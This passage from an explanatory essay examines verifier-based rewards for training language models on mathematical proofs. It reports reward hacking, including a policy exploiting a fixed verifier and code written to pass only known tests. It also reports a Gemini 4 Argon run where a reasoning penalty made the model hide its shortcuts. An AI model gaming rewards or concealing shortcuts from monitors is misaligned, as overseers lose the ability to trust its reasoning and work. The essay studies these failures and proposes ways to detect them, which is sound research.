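When the verifier catches the flaw, the model gets a higher reward for reporting it than for calling the proof perfect, and a still higher one for fixing it first. When the verifier misses the flaw, reporting it lowers the reward by 0.24. Training therefore teaches the model to agree with the verifier, which is useful only where the verifier is right.

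As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues generated several analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every criticism several times. They gave the proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no criticism. They sent other proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling.

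Repeated analyses help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, eight analyses have a 94 percent chance of finding it at least once. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, extra analyses don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score. The risk is greater here because each proof-writing model started as a copy of the current verifier, so the two probably share many weaknesses.

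The contest results are better evidence because human experts graded the proofs. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest in which the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. A reward based on reading the reasoning can therefore produce proofs that both human experts and the verifier accept. The results come from a complete system with a very large search, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

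### What these rewards cost

Checking proofs can take a lot of computation, as in the search used for the contests. It began with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each. In every round, the system paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair, making 512 new proofs. If each new proof also gets 64 analyses, a round requires 32,768 analyses, and the search could run for 16 rounds.

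Filtering solutions before training can take less computing than training on all of them. *Beyond Correctness* estimates that training on a solution takes about three times as much computing as generating it. If scoring a solution takes as much as generating it, then generating and scoring 16 solutions and training on 8 takes 56 units, where one unit is the computing needed to generate one solution. Generating 16 and training on all of them takes 64. With the same amount of computing, the filter still gave higher accuracy than the outcome reward, with the clearest gain on the hardest problems.

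Step-based rewards often make solutions longer. Some of the extra length is useful, because a complete argument takes more space than a guess. Mang and colleagues argue that their model wasn't padding its solutions to earn marks, since longer solutions were somewhat less likely to pass Gemini's check. But hard problems could lead to both longer solutions and more failures, so comparing long and short solutions to the same problem would be a better test.

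False alarms are worst for sound but unusual solutions. A verifier may reject a method because it rarely appeared in the training data, and a rubric may require an intermediate result that another valid method never needs. *Beyond Correctness* acknowledges that filtering could remove such solutions. With a pass-or-fail reward, training favours whichever approach passes more often, so it will favour a familiar flawed method that passes 60 percent of the time over an unusual sound one that passes half the time.

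The policy model changes during training and can learn to exploit a verifier that stays fixed. Mang and colleagues kept their rubric model fixed and warn that it may become less reliable as the policy model improves. Shao and colleagues updated their verifier in every round, which deals with some new errors but requires more training. Developers can also keep a different verifier out of training and compare its scores with the training verifier's over time. If the training verifier's scores rise while the other's stay flat, the policy model is probably learning to exploit the training verifier. Human checks are still necessary because both verifiers could miss the same flaws.

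### When a penalty hides the problem

A reward that penalises what a model writes can change the writing without changing the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accidental example at Google. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was meant for the model's output but was also applied to its written reasoning.

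Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

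If the 26 percent rise is in the total number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the change, though one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

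The same thing could happen with mathematical guesses. Suppose a model finds one pair of numbers by trial and writes, "I could not find another, so I will assume that this is the only one." A verifier should reject this step. If training makes the model write "clearly, no other pair exists" instead, the step has the same gap but no longer includes the open admission. A verifier that reacts to hesitant wording will reward the change, while one that requires a proof will reject both versions.

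The comparison with shortcuts also fails here, because in a mathematical solution the written argument is the work under review. When a model cheats on a programming task, for example by writing code that works only for the known tests, the cheating remains in the code even if the reasoning omits it. Deleting a false equation from a mathematical solution leaves a gap that a good verifier can detect, and replacing it with a valid derivation fixes the flaw. Many flaws are also plain mistakes, such as a wrong sign, that the model never mentioned, so there is no admission for training to remove.

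The risk therefore depends on which text the reward covers. Many reasoning models work through a problem at length before writing a final solution. If a verifier scores only the final solution, the model can guess and make false starts in the earlier text without losing reward, but the final solution still has to justify each step. Scoring the earlier text too would penalise useful exploration and encourage the model to leave out signs of guessing.

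Separating the working-out from the final solution doesn't completely remove the pressure to hide guesses, because the same model writes both and habits from one can spread to the other. A sound final solution also doesn't show how the model found the answer, which matters to people who read the working-out to learn how the model behaves. To detect hiding, developers can track how often the model mentions guesses in its working-out and how often people find unsupported steps in its final solutions. If the model mentions guesses less often but unsupported steps don't become less common, the reward is changing what the model reports more than how it reasons.
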